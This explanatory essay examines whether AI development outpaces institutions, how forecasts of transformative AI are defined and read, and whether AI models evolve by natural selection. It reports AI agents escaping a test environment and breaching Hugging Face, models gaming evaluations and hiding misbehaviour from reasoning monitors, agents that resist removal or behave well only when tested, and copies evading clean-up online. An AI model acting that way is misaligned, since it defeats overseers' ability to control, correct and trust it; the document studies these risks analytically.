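# Whether AI Development Could Outpace Human Institutions, and How Forecasts of Transformative AI Have Moved

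## What does it mean to say that AI could outpace human institutions?

People who say that artificial intelligence (AI) could outpace human institutions think that AI systems gain abilities, and change the societies that use them, faster than governments, courts and similar bodies can find out what is happening and respond. Some historians, biologists and AI researchers have argued this. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Leicht and Singer (2026) write that AI capabilities are moving fast and that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up.

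In this debate, an institution is any body with the standing to make or enforce rules for AI, including legislatures, courts, regulators and international bodies. The internal governance of AI companies also counts, because it is often the first control applied to a new system. Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert advisers. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

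### Four speeds

Arguments about pace tend to slide between four rates of change that have little to do with one another.

Biological evolution is change in the inherited traits of a population over generations. It hardly alters human bodies and brains over a few decades. People in the debate mostly mention it to compare its pace with that of AI, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari does.

Capability growth is change in what the best AI systems can do, which researchers track with tests. Bengio and colleagues report that at the start of 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person just under ten minutes. A year later, they could reliably finish some that take a person about half an hour. The same systems still failed at some tasks that look much easier, such as counting the objects in a picture, so a single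 measure of capability leaves out a lot.

The spread of AI through the economy is a separate matter, because a system can exist for years before a hospital or tax office uses it. People adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and by early 2026 at least 700 million used leading AI systems every week. Use varied widely, from more than half the population in some countries to probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

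Institutions also take time to notice a change, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, defines this lag in a way that one could in principle measure. It runs from a measurable change in how people use the technology until an institution has a response able to deal with the consequences. Public statements and early consultations do not count as such a response. Part of the delay is "observational lag", the time before an institution can even see the change, which depends on how often firms must report, how late the reports come and what share of the machines in use they cover. An agency may therefore react within weeks to everything reported to it and still be years behind,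 if the reports cover a tenth of what is happening.

These rates are measured in different units (generations, test scores, users, years), so they cannot be compared directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the gap may widen when AI's capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them, but only within a specified context and on fixed scales that allow a comparison. Most statements about AI and the law do not meet these conditions.

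Where it does hold, institutions can improve and fall behind at the same time. Suppose an inspectorate can examine 10 AI systems a year when 20 need examining. Two years later it has doubled its staff and can examine 20, but 100 now need it, so the share it covers has dropped from a half to a fifth.

### What being outpaced would look like

The clearest sign that AI is outpacing institutions would be rules and inquiries that arrive after the harm. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) cite the breach in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* to argue that competition is pushing AI into use faster than anyone can control it. The breach only partly supports their argument. METR, a nonprofit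 that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in late August, which is quick for any institution. But the investigation came after the breach, which happened during a test, when the agents were not supposed to touch anything outside the test environment.

Regulators may also be unable to check what companies tell them. Bengio and colleagues write that testing models before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Developers have the same problem. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes the AI company Anthropic, which warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is weaker evidence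 than it looks. Still, a regulator who relies on a developer's own tests cannot learn more about a model from them than the developer can.

Kornbluh's essay also gives a counterexample, which shows that public bodies can check some things for themselves. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, posed as would-be attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. However, the chatbots were already in public use when the investigators tested them.

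A third sign is harder to spot because decisions can pass to machines without anyone choosing to transfer them. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* describes how this happens in the workplace. Firms hand over a few tasks within a job at a time, but the institutions that oversee labour are set up to deal with whole jobs and whole firms. Because no job disappears on a particular day, nothing triggers a review. The same could happen in government. If officials in a benefits office approve nearly every recommendation a program makes, the program is in effect deciding, even if the law gives that decision to the officials.

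Institutions can also act too early. Because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks builds up slowly, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too soon, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed. A slow response is sometimes a careful one, which is a reason to judge institutions by both how quickly they respond and whether the response works.

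### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

How much time institutions have to adapt depends on when AI's largest effects arrive. Forecasters most often describe this as the arrival of transformative AI or artificial general intelligence.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which an AI system or technology can meet in any of these ways:

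- It could do, without human help, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

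The definition sets a much higher bar than the everyday sense of "transformative". Muehlhauser later admitted in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it. Consultants were already writing about AI transforming business in the 2010s, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that such effects fall far short of an industrial revolution.

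Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is instead defined by its consequences, so a system that sped up scientific research tenfold but could do little else might be transformative without being general. Karnofsky chose the looser term, "transformative AI", partly to include such cases.

The meaning of AGI has become less settled. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Part of the confusion is that people now conflate how broad an intelligence is with how advanced it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) could barely hold a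 conversation, but people could ask them about anything. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford concluded from that breadth that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet to learn what it knows.

When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. A test would not have settled the question either, because a model's score can depend on the software used with it. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the aim of an unfamiliar environment without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9%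 with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

A change of definition can move a forecast by years even when the forecasters stay the same. Metaculus is a website that pools the predictions of its users, and it runs two questions on the arrival of general AI. The stronger one dates from August 2020 (Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set it), and it asks for a single system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to unmask it, with images and audio files allowed as well as text. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, repeats this condition. The system must also have robotic skills, according to the Longterm Wiki. The other question asks only for "weakly general" AI. In October 2025 the Metaculus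 page showed October 2033 for the stronger milestone and August 2027 for the weaker one. A reader who saw the two dates in two newspapers might think that experts were six years apart, when the whole difference lay in the wording. (By early December 2026 Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved to April 2030.)

The research institute Epoch AI had the same difficulty when it reviewed ten forecasts. The forecasts did not all use the same definition of their milestone, and Epoch advised readers to treat any average of them with extra caution.

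### Timelines, medians and modes

A timeline is a forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive. It is usually a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible dates. For example, in September 2025, Metaculus users answering *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance of arrival by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by May 2030, with 2.2% left for dates after 2200. The 25% just before the median date covered 15 months, while the 25% just after it covered 37. Most AI timelines are skewed this way, with probability concentrated in the near future and a long tail of later dates.

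Two dates commonly stand in for the whole curve. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The mode is the single most likely year. On a lopsided curve they can lie far apart, as in this invented forecast from the end of 2026:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
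| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
| 2031 | 7% | 59% |
| 2032 | 5% | 64% |
| 2033 | 4% | 68% |
| 2034 | 3% | 71% |
| 2035 | 3% | 74% |
| Later or never | 26% | |

The modal year is 2027, because no other single year has a higher chance. The median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. Both dates describe the same opinion, so if the forecaster mentions 2027 in one interview and 2030 in the next, a journalist may wrongly report a three-year delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had to correct several newspapers that made this kind of comparison (AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). This forecaster also thinks there is an 82% chance that the event won't happen in 2027, so naming a modal year is not the same as predicting that the event will happen then.

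The opposite mistake is also possible. If the forecaster becomes more doubtful and moves ten percentage points of probability from 2028–2030 to the years after 2035, the mode stays at 2027 but the median moves later, to 2032.

A forecaster's median date also moves later as time passes without the milestone arriving. Suppose 2027 ends without the milestone and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The remaining 82 points of probability now make up the whole forecast, so the new median falls at the end of 2031, when the running total from 2028 onwards reaches 41. That is more than a year later than the old median. A forecaster whose median did not change over the same twelve months has become more confident of an early arrival.

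### The argument as a chain

With these terms in place, the argument that AI could outpace institutions comes down to four statements, each of which leans on the one before:

1. AI improves very fast.
2. Institutions cannot speed up enough to match it.
3. The effects of AI arrive before institutions have adapted.
4. People then lose control over AI, or their control weakens.

Researchers can check whether AI is improving very fast mainly by measuring it. They can disagree about which tests to trust, but anyone can plot the scores on existing tests.

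The claim about institutions combines a matter of record, how long past laws took, with a judgement that institutions *cannot* go faster. A serious objection to that judgement is that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all ended up with standards and regulators that manage their hazards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* grants this and replies that past adaptation shows improvement is possible but does not settle whether the safeguards will be good enough in a given case. The reply is fair, but it gives no reason to expect failure either.

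Whether AI's effects arrive before institutions respond depends partly on how quickly people adopt AI, which can be measured, and partly on when AI reaches the milestone, which has to be forecast. On the hypothetical timeline above, a law that takes effect at the start of 2030 has a 43% chance of coming after the milestone. Someone whose median forecast is 2060 would expect the same law to take effect well before it.

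The step from weakened to lost control relies most heavily on judgement, because evidence for weakened control is much easier to find. An inspectorate that covers a fifth of its field has weaker control than before, but it can still hire people or persuade a court to halt a product. Lost control would mean that no such remedy remained. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not predict that AI will eliminate humanity.

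The bodies that have to keep up with AI are parliaments and agencies, which can change within a few years when necessary. Biological evolution plays no part in the chain, so whether AI develops a hundred or a hundred million times faster than living things evolve makes no difference to whether the four statements are true.

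## Is AI development millions of times faster than biological evolution?

Harari has compared the speed of AI with that of biology at least twice. He told the CogX festival in London that AI was then like an amoeba (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). He said that evolution needed "hundreds of thousands of years" to get from amoebas to dinosaurs, but that an AI amoeba could become a *T. rex* "within 10 or 20 years".

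The phrase "millions of times faster" comes from a talk in Tokyo in March 2025, according to the hosts' write-up, Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025). The university's president asked Harari why he now wrote mostly about information technology, when he had once named nuclear war, biotechnology and information technology as the major global threats. Harari replied that biotechnology could also change the world dramatically but takes much longer, and that AI advances are "millions of times faster than biological advances".

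In that context, "biological advances" probably means advances in biotechnology. If so, the claim is very hard to defend, because a millionfold difference in speed would mean that one day of AI research matches about 2,700 years of work in biology laboratories. The claim is at least plausible if it refers to evolution.

### From amoeba to dinosaur

Harari's figure for the time evolution took to get from amoebas to dinosaurs is far too low. Theobald (1999), in *29+ Evidences for Macroevolution*, dates the oldest fossils of eukaryotes (organisms with a cell nucleus, such as amoebas) to about 1.75 billion years ago and the age of the dinosaurs to between 250 and 65 million years ago. Dinosaurs did not descend from any living amoeba, but if we count from the oldest eukaryotes, the step took at least 1.5 billion years. Counting from the first animals, about 580 million years ago, gives 330 million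 years.

Dividing each figure by Harari's 10 or 20 years gives very different answers:

| Length of the biological step | Ratio if AI takes 20 years | Ratio if AI takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years (one reading of "hundreds of thousands") | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 330 million years (first animals to first dinosaurs) | 17 million | 33 million |
| 1.5 billion years (first eukaryotes to first dinosaurs) | 75 million | 150 million |

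"Millions" therefore does not follow from the numbers Harari gave in London, though it would be a conservative estimate with the correct dates. The bigger weakness is that the 10 or 20 years was a prediction, and nobody has said what an AI system would have to do to count as a *T. rex*, so there is no way to tell when AI has reached that stage.

### Why digital systems can change quickly

There are still good reasons to expect AI to change faster than animals do. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives one. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Digital hardware runs the same weights in the same way everywhere, so thousands of identical copies can each study different data, work out how their weights should change, and average the changes. Every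 copy then has what all of them learned.

People cannot do this. A person's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of one brain and dies with it unless they teach it to others, which is slow. Hinton writes that this difference lets chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini learn thousands of times more than any one person. He is comparing chatbots with what one person learns in a lifetime, so the comparison cannot support a figure for how much faster AI develops than evolution.

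Inheritance in animals is slower still. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, points out that genes pass from parents to offspring, so the length of a generation limits how fast a useful mutation can spread. Mutations are also random, whereas engineers change AI systems on purpose, and the training procedure calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error.

AI's advantage over living things must come mostly from how much each new version differs from the one before, more than from short generations. If a company releases a new model every four months, it gets through 60 models in a human generation of 20 years, and a factor of 60 is far short of a million. Bacteria that produce a new generation every hour go through about 2,900 generations between two such releases. Gould's *The Paradox of the Visibly Irrelevant* describes an experiment in which Richard Lenski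 and Michael Travisano followed 12 populations of *E. coli* for 10,000 generations. The cells grew rapidly larger for about the first 2,000 generations, but their size hardly changed over the last 5,000.

### A rate in darwins

Biologists have a unit for the speed of evolution. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed it in 1949, as Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, recounts. One darwin is an increase or decrease in size by a factor of *e* (about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms) per million years. For a trait that goes from size x₁ to size x₂ in t million years,

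rate in darwins = ln(x₂ / x₁) / t

A bone that lengthens from 10 to 27 centimetres in a million years evolves at about one darwin. If it did so in a thousand years, the rate would be about 1,000 darwins.

The nearest thing to a measurable trait in AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows by a factor of *e* every 189 days (131/ln 2), or 0.52 years. A darwin is a change by a factor of *e* in a million years, so this rate is about 1.9 million darwins. Bengio and colleagues reported slower growth for programming tasks, roughly a tripling in a year, which is around 1.1 million darwins.

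In a 1983 paper in *Science*, Gingerich compared rates of change in fossils, in species that had colonised new places within recorded history, and in laboratory experiments where people chose which animals would breed. Theobald summarises the results, to which the last column adds the comparison with AI:

| Source of the rates | Average (darwins) | Fastest (darwins) | AI's 1.9 million darwins as a multiple of the average |
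|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil record | 0.6 | 32 | 3.2 million |
| Colonising species | 370 | 80,000 | 5,200 |
| Laboratory selection | 60,000 | 200,000 | 32 |

AI development is millions of times faster than the average rate of change in fossils. It is about 30 times faster than change in animals bred for a trait in the laboratory, and less than ten times faster than the fastest of those changes. Gingerich's list was not exhaustive. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* cites a rate of 395,880 darwins among present-day animals, about a fifth of the figure for AI.

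### Why short intervals give high rates

Gingerich's main finding in 1983 was that measured rates of evolution are systematically higher over shorter intervals. Higher rates measured over shorter intervals therefore don't show that evolution has sped up since the dinosaurs.

If a species' body size differs by 10% between two measurements taken ten years apart, the rate of change is about 9,500 darwins. If the measurements are a million years apart, the rate is about 0.1 darwins, because the same change is divided by a longer time. In real populations, the total amount of change is often nearly independent of the time over which biologists measure it, a pattern that *Fluctuating selection* calls the Gingerich rule.

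Evolutionary change doesn't keep adding up, partly because it can reverse. A beak may thicken during a drought and thin again when the rain returns, so most of the change cancels out over a long period. Bodies also have limits. Frozen Evolution's *Evolutionary rates measured over shorter periods of time are much higher* gives the example of people growing one millimetre taller each generation, or about every 20 years. No laboratory experiment could detect so small a change, yet after a million years people would be more than 50 metres tall. Experiments therefore detect only changes too fast to continue for long, while fossils record the slower changes that lasted.

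Gould drew the same lesson from guppies in Trinidad. After biologists moved some of them to pools with few predators, the fish evolved at 3,700 to 45,000 darwins, while major trends in the fossil record run at 0.1 to 1. If such rapid changes simply added up, the whole history of life would have taken only a moment of geological time. According to Theobald, a steady 400 darwins, close to the average for colonising species, would turn a mouse into an elephant in 10,000 years. But the University of Bristol's *Mouse to elephant?* reports that a change of that size takes 24 million generations.

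Biologists still disagree about how informative the pattern is about evolution. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reanalysed six well-known datasets and found that differences in the time interval alone explained over 99% of the variation in the relationship between rate and time. They argue that much of the pattern results from plotting a rate against time, which is the rate's own denominator. They recommend looking at how much change accumulates over time instead.

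The effect works differently for AI. A trait that always moves in one direction at a steady pace has the same rate over any interval, as Gingerich showed with a simulated series. The time horizon has grown roughly like this for several years, so the short interval does not inflate its rate of 1.9 million darwins as it would the rate for a beak measured during one drought. But no one has measured the time horizon over a longer period. If the trend held for another ten years, a time horizon of one hour would grow to about 250 million hours, or over 100,000 years of full-time work for one person, and the measure would no longer mean much.

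### Comparing like with like

Stockwell, Hendry and Kinnison (2003) advise judging whether a rate is fast or slow relative to the interval over which it was measured. That rules out comparing a few years of AI progress with millions of years of fossils.

Perreault made a fairer comparison possible while testing the common assumption that culture evolves faster than biology. The study compared 573 rates of change in human technologies, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates for animals in the wild and in the fossil record, all in darwins. It then estimated the typical rate for each group over equal intervals. Over one year, animal bodies change at 14,707 darwins and technologies at 21,989. Over a thousand years, the rates are 61 and 349.

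Measured over one year, the time horizon of AI grows about 130 times as fast as a typical animal trait changes and about 90 times as fast as a typical technology in the sample. Over five years, Perreault's fitted lines would put both ratios in the hundreds. These differences are large but far below a millionfold. The fastest-changing technology in the sample, iron and steel arrow points from Saskatchewan, changed in length at 614,969 darwins, about a third of the rate for AI.

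Even these ratios depend on treating a time horizon like the length of a bone. Darwins can describe the growth of any positive number, whether or not the growth means the same thing. If an AI system's success rate on a test rises from 50% to 90% in a year, that is a rate of about 590,000 darwins. But its failure rate has dropped from 50% to 10%, which is 1.6 million darwins, and both figures describe the same improvement.

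Biologists have a partial remedy for this problem. Gingerich prefers a unit called the haldane, which measures change in standard deviations per generation, and so relative to the variation already present in a population. The haldane is hard to apply to AI, which has no agreed generation and no obvious population. Perreault avoided it partly because the length of a generation is also unclear for pots.

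### Where AI's clock starts

Another objection is that AI did not begin from nothing. Scaruffi (2018) complains in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that people marvel at a machine that learned to recognise a cat in a few years, when evolution took millions of years to produce an animal that could. He argues that the machine came out of those millions of years, not out of ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, because evolution first had to produce the engineers who built it.

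Large language models inherit knowledge as well as their design, because they learn from text that people wrote. Much of what looks like fast learning comes from absorbing knowledge that people took centuries to work out.

How much this matters depends on the comparison. It seriously weakens the amoeba analogy, which needs a starting point for AI. If AI development began with ENIAC in 1945, it has taken about 80 years, and 1.5 billion years of evolution is 19 million times as long. If it began with the first *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago, the ratio falls to 5,000. If all of evolution counts as preparation, AI took longer to develop than dinosaurs did. Some forecasters have tried to estimate how much computation evolution performed, as a guide to what building AI might require.

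The objection weakens the calculation in darwins much less, because that calculation measures how fast a capability is growing now, regardless of where it came from. A system that starts from everything people have written can still improve quickly. But its head start does suggest that technology is a better baseline than biology, because AI, like other technologies, builds on earlier inventions.

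### What people adapt with

Harari is right that human biology will not keep up. Even at 370 darwins, the average rate of evolution for colonising species, a trait changes by less than 1% in 20 years.

But institutions adapt through cultural change, which can be quick or very slow, so comparing AI development with biological evolution doesn't show how fast they can adapt. Perreault notes that Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years, and that conformity and the punishment of people who break a group's norms slow change. Perreault also cautions that rates for arrowheads and pots may not apply to institutions, political structures or the performance of modern information technology.

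Harari's London talk also compared AI with industrialisation, which is more useful than comparing it with evolution. He conceded that people had issued similar warnings about steam engines and aeroplanes, and that things had turned out all right in the end. But with industrialisation, this took "a century, a century and a half" of failed experiments, among which Taylor reports that Harari counted imperialism, communism and Nazism. That is 5 to 15 times as long as the 10 or 20 years given for AI. Both time spans are rough, and the one for AI is a guess about the future. If they are anywhere near right, institutions would have to adapt about ten times as fast as they did to industry, which is a serious problem even though it is far less than a millionfold difference.

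## Do AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Harari used evolution as a measure of speed, and that comparison works whether or not AI itself evolves. Some researchers make the stronger claim that AI systems undergo natural selection as animals do, or soon will. If they are right, institutions face the effects of selection as well as speed, because every rule that removes some AI systems and misses others would influence what later systems are like, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria.

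### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out what natural selection requires. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote three conditions from that paper in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025):

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. These differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Parents that leave many descendants tend to have offspring that also leave many.

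The conditions for natural selection are usually called variation, differential reproduction and inheritance. None of them requires genes or even life, and Darwin extended the idea to languages.

AI models vary because companies train them on different data for different purposes, and customers adapt them further. Copies of one model running in a data centre do not vary, so the relevant population is the models themselves.

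Models also inherit traits from earlier models. Developers often build a new model by adjusting an old one, training on its output, or reusing its design and data. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts all of these as "retention", which requires only that each version resemble the one before. Lewontin's 1970 wording is slightly stricter and requires that successful versions tend to have successful successors. AI probably meets this condition too, because the successor to a popular model starts with its predecessor's strengths and many of its users.

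People copy some AI models widely and retire others, which is a form of differential reproduction. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, compares this with web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it failed on more and more websites, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread into a rival's product.

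Training a single model is not natural selection, because it changes one network and there is no population for selection to act on.

Hendrycks also relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of descendants an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between descendants and their parent. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes during transmission.

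In a hypothetical example, one chatbot flatters users in 20% of its answers and another does so in 40%. Users prefer the second, so developers base three new models on it and one on the first. If each new model flatters exactly as often as its parent, the average rises from 30% to 35%. If the developers also train each new model to flatter ten percentage points less than its parent, the average falls to 25%. Selection for flattery is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the developers' training more than offsets it.

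AI models evolve by natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but so do web browsers and most other products that compete in a market. Meeting this definition is therefore not in itself a reason to worry that AI will take over. The dispute is about what kinds of AI the process will produce.

### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI, by the following steps:

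1. Companies and states compete, so they hand more and more work to AI agents that are cheaper and faster than people. When months of checks turn up nothing wrong, the checks look like a waste and firms drop them.
2. The agents have different limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught.
3. The agent with weaker limits has more options, so it tends to do better. Competitors copy it or lose business.
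4. Agents that are hard to remove last longer. A firm that can easily switch off one agent, but would disrupt its own operations by switching off another, will probably keep the second.
5. People gradually lose their say over which agents spread, particularly once AI systems design their own successors.

In the technical sense used here, an agent is "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. This habit can spread without the lions knowing anything about genes.

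Evolution has also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks considers how it might do so between AI and people. Animals return favours, but only while the other party has something to offer, and people may eventually have little that an advanced AI needs. Animals also help their relatives. Under a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964, helping can spread if r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Between a person and an AI system, r is close to zero. Hendrycks notes that people are much more closely related to cows, and would not want AI to treat them as they treat cows. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but a group made up only of AI systems might do better than one that includes people. A very intelligent AI might also work out that it should be good to people, but this would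 keep people safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths favour human interests, and the AI acts on them.

Most of Hendrycks's argument is reasoning about the future. His main historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand and control since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using rules that engineers could read. That is true, and it makes bad traits harder to spot, but it doesn't show that selfish traits have spread.

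### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich think the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, which do not specify who or what does the selecting. But the evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals, which evolve without anyone selecting them.

Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary, they inherit traits and some leave more puppies than others. But people have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates. By that test, AI was thoroughly domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing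 with other models in the wild.

Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI for lethality while keeping full control of its reproduction. Domestication does change the forecast, which now depends on what the breeders want.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply in an appendix. He wrote that an agent that understands how people are testing it may behave well only during the test. A developer who breeds selfishness out of an agent may lose to one who does not. Once people depend on an agent, it may be too late to select against it.

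Boudry and Friederich answer that the first point is nearly circular, because an agent that hides its selfishness to survive must already be selfish. A truly Darwinian account would have to explain how deception built up over many versions without developers noticing and selecting against it.

However, a flawed test can also produce concealment without any earlier intent to deceive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing it down. This was still domestication because people did the selecting, but they selected for concealment without wanting to.

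Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer in competitive industries. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers care about it, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. Another difference favours Hendrycks's argument. An unsafe airline endangers its own customers, but a company whose AI agent breaks the law on its behalf may profit while someone else bears the harm. Companies will not select against such agents unless the law makes them pay for the harm.

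### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree. They use a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009, which places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. One dimension is how accurately individuals copy themselves. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

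Typical animal populations sit near one corner of this space and are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Others are marginal. Empires grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating. On the dimensions that matter most in this debate, AI models are also a long way from the paradigm:

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI models today |
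|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Nearly perfect |
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes |
| Size of each change | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Route of inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rivals |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

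Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. They add that an AI system that redesigned itself would not move back towards the paradigm, because it would choose its changes with foresight, as engineers do. Such a system might still be extremely dangerous, but not because of natural selection.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry addressed the question in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper is about systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In its "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In its "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control. These scenarios match what Boudry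 and Friederich call domestication and going feral.

The PNAS paper is more pessimistic about breeding. Farmers select for traits such as coat colour or milk taste, which don't affect their ability to control the animal. AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a system deceive them or escape. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have bred chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that a narrow program can become more skilled and remain controllable. It is weaker evidence about agents that write software and use the internet, because they would need those same skills to escape.

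AI could also evolve in ways that most animals can't, by inheriting what earlier versions learned and by taking working code from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares taking code to the way bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by copying genes from quite different bacteria instead of by mutating. Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI has a lot of this horizontal transfer but conclude that it makes the process less Darwinian. Both views can be right, because a process can be a poor example of natural selection and still spread a dangerous ability quickly.

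The most important warning in the PNAS paper is about imperfect control. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI agent are loose on the internet and 10 of them have a trait that lets them evade removal. A clean-up that deletes 99% of the others leaves about 100 ordinary copies and 10 evaders, which raises the evaders' share from 0.1% to 9%. If the population grows back to its old size and defenders repeat the clean-up, the share reaches 91%. If the first clean-up had deleted only half of the ordinary copies, it would have raised the share to 0.2%. A strong but incomplete measure therefore selects for evasion much more than a weak one does.

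This doesn't mean that strong measures are a mistake. The first clean-up still removed almost 99% of the agents, and the evaders took over only because the survivors could multiply again. Evaders don't take over if the survivors cannot copy themselves, or if no copy has the trait to begin with. The proposed safeguards therefore focus on replication. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. They also want regulators to treat fine-tuned versions, merged models and small add-ons as genetic material, because these carry traits from one system to another.

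Such control would be hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify. A government could license the companies that train large models, but it would struggle to count the copies on private computers.

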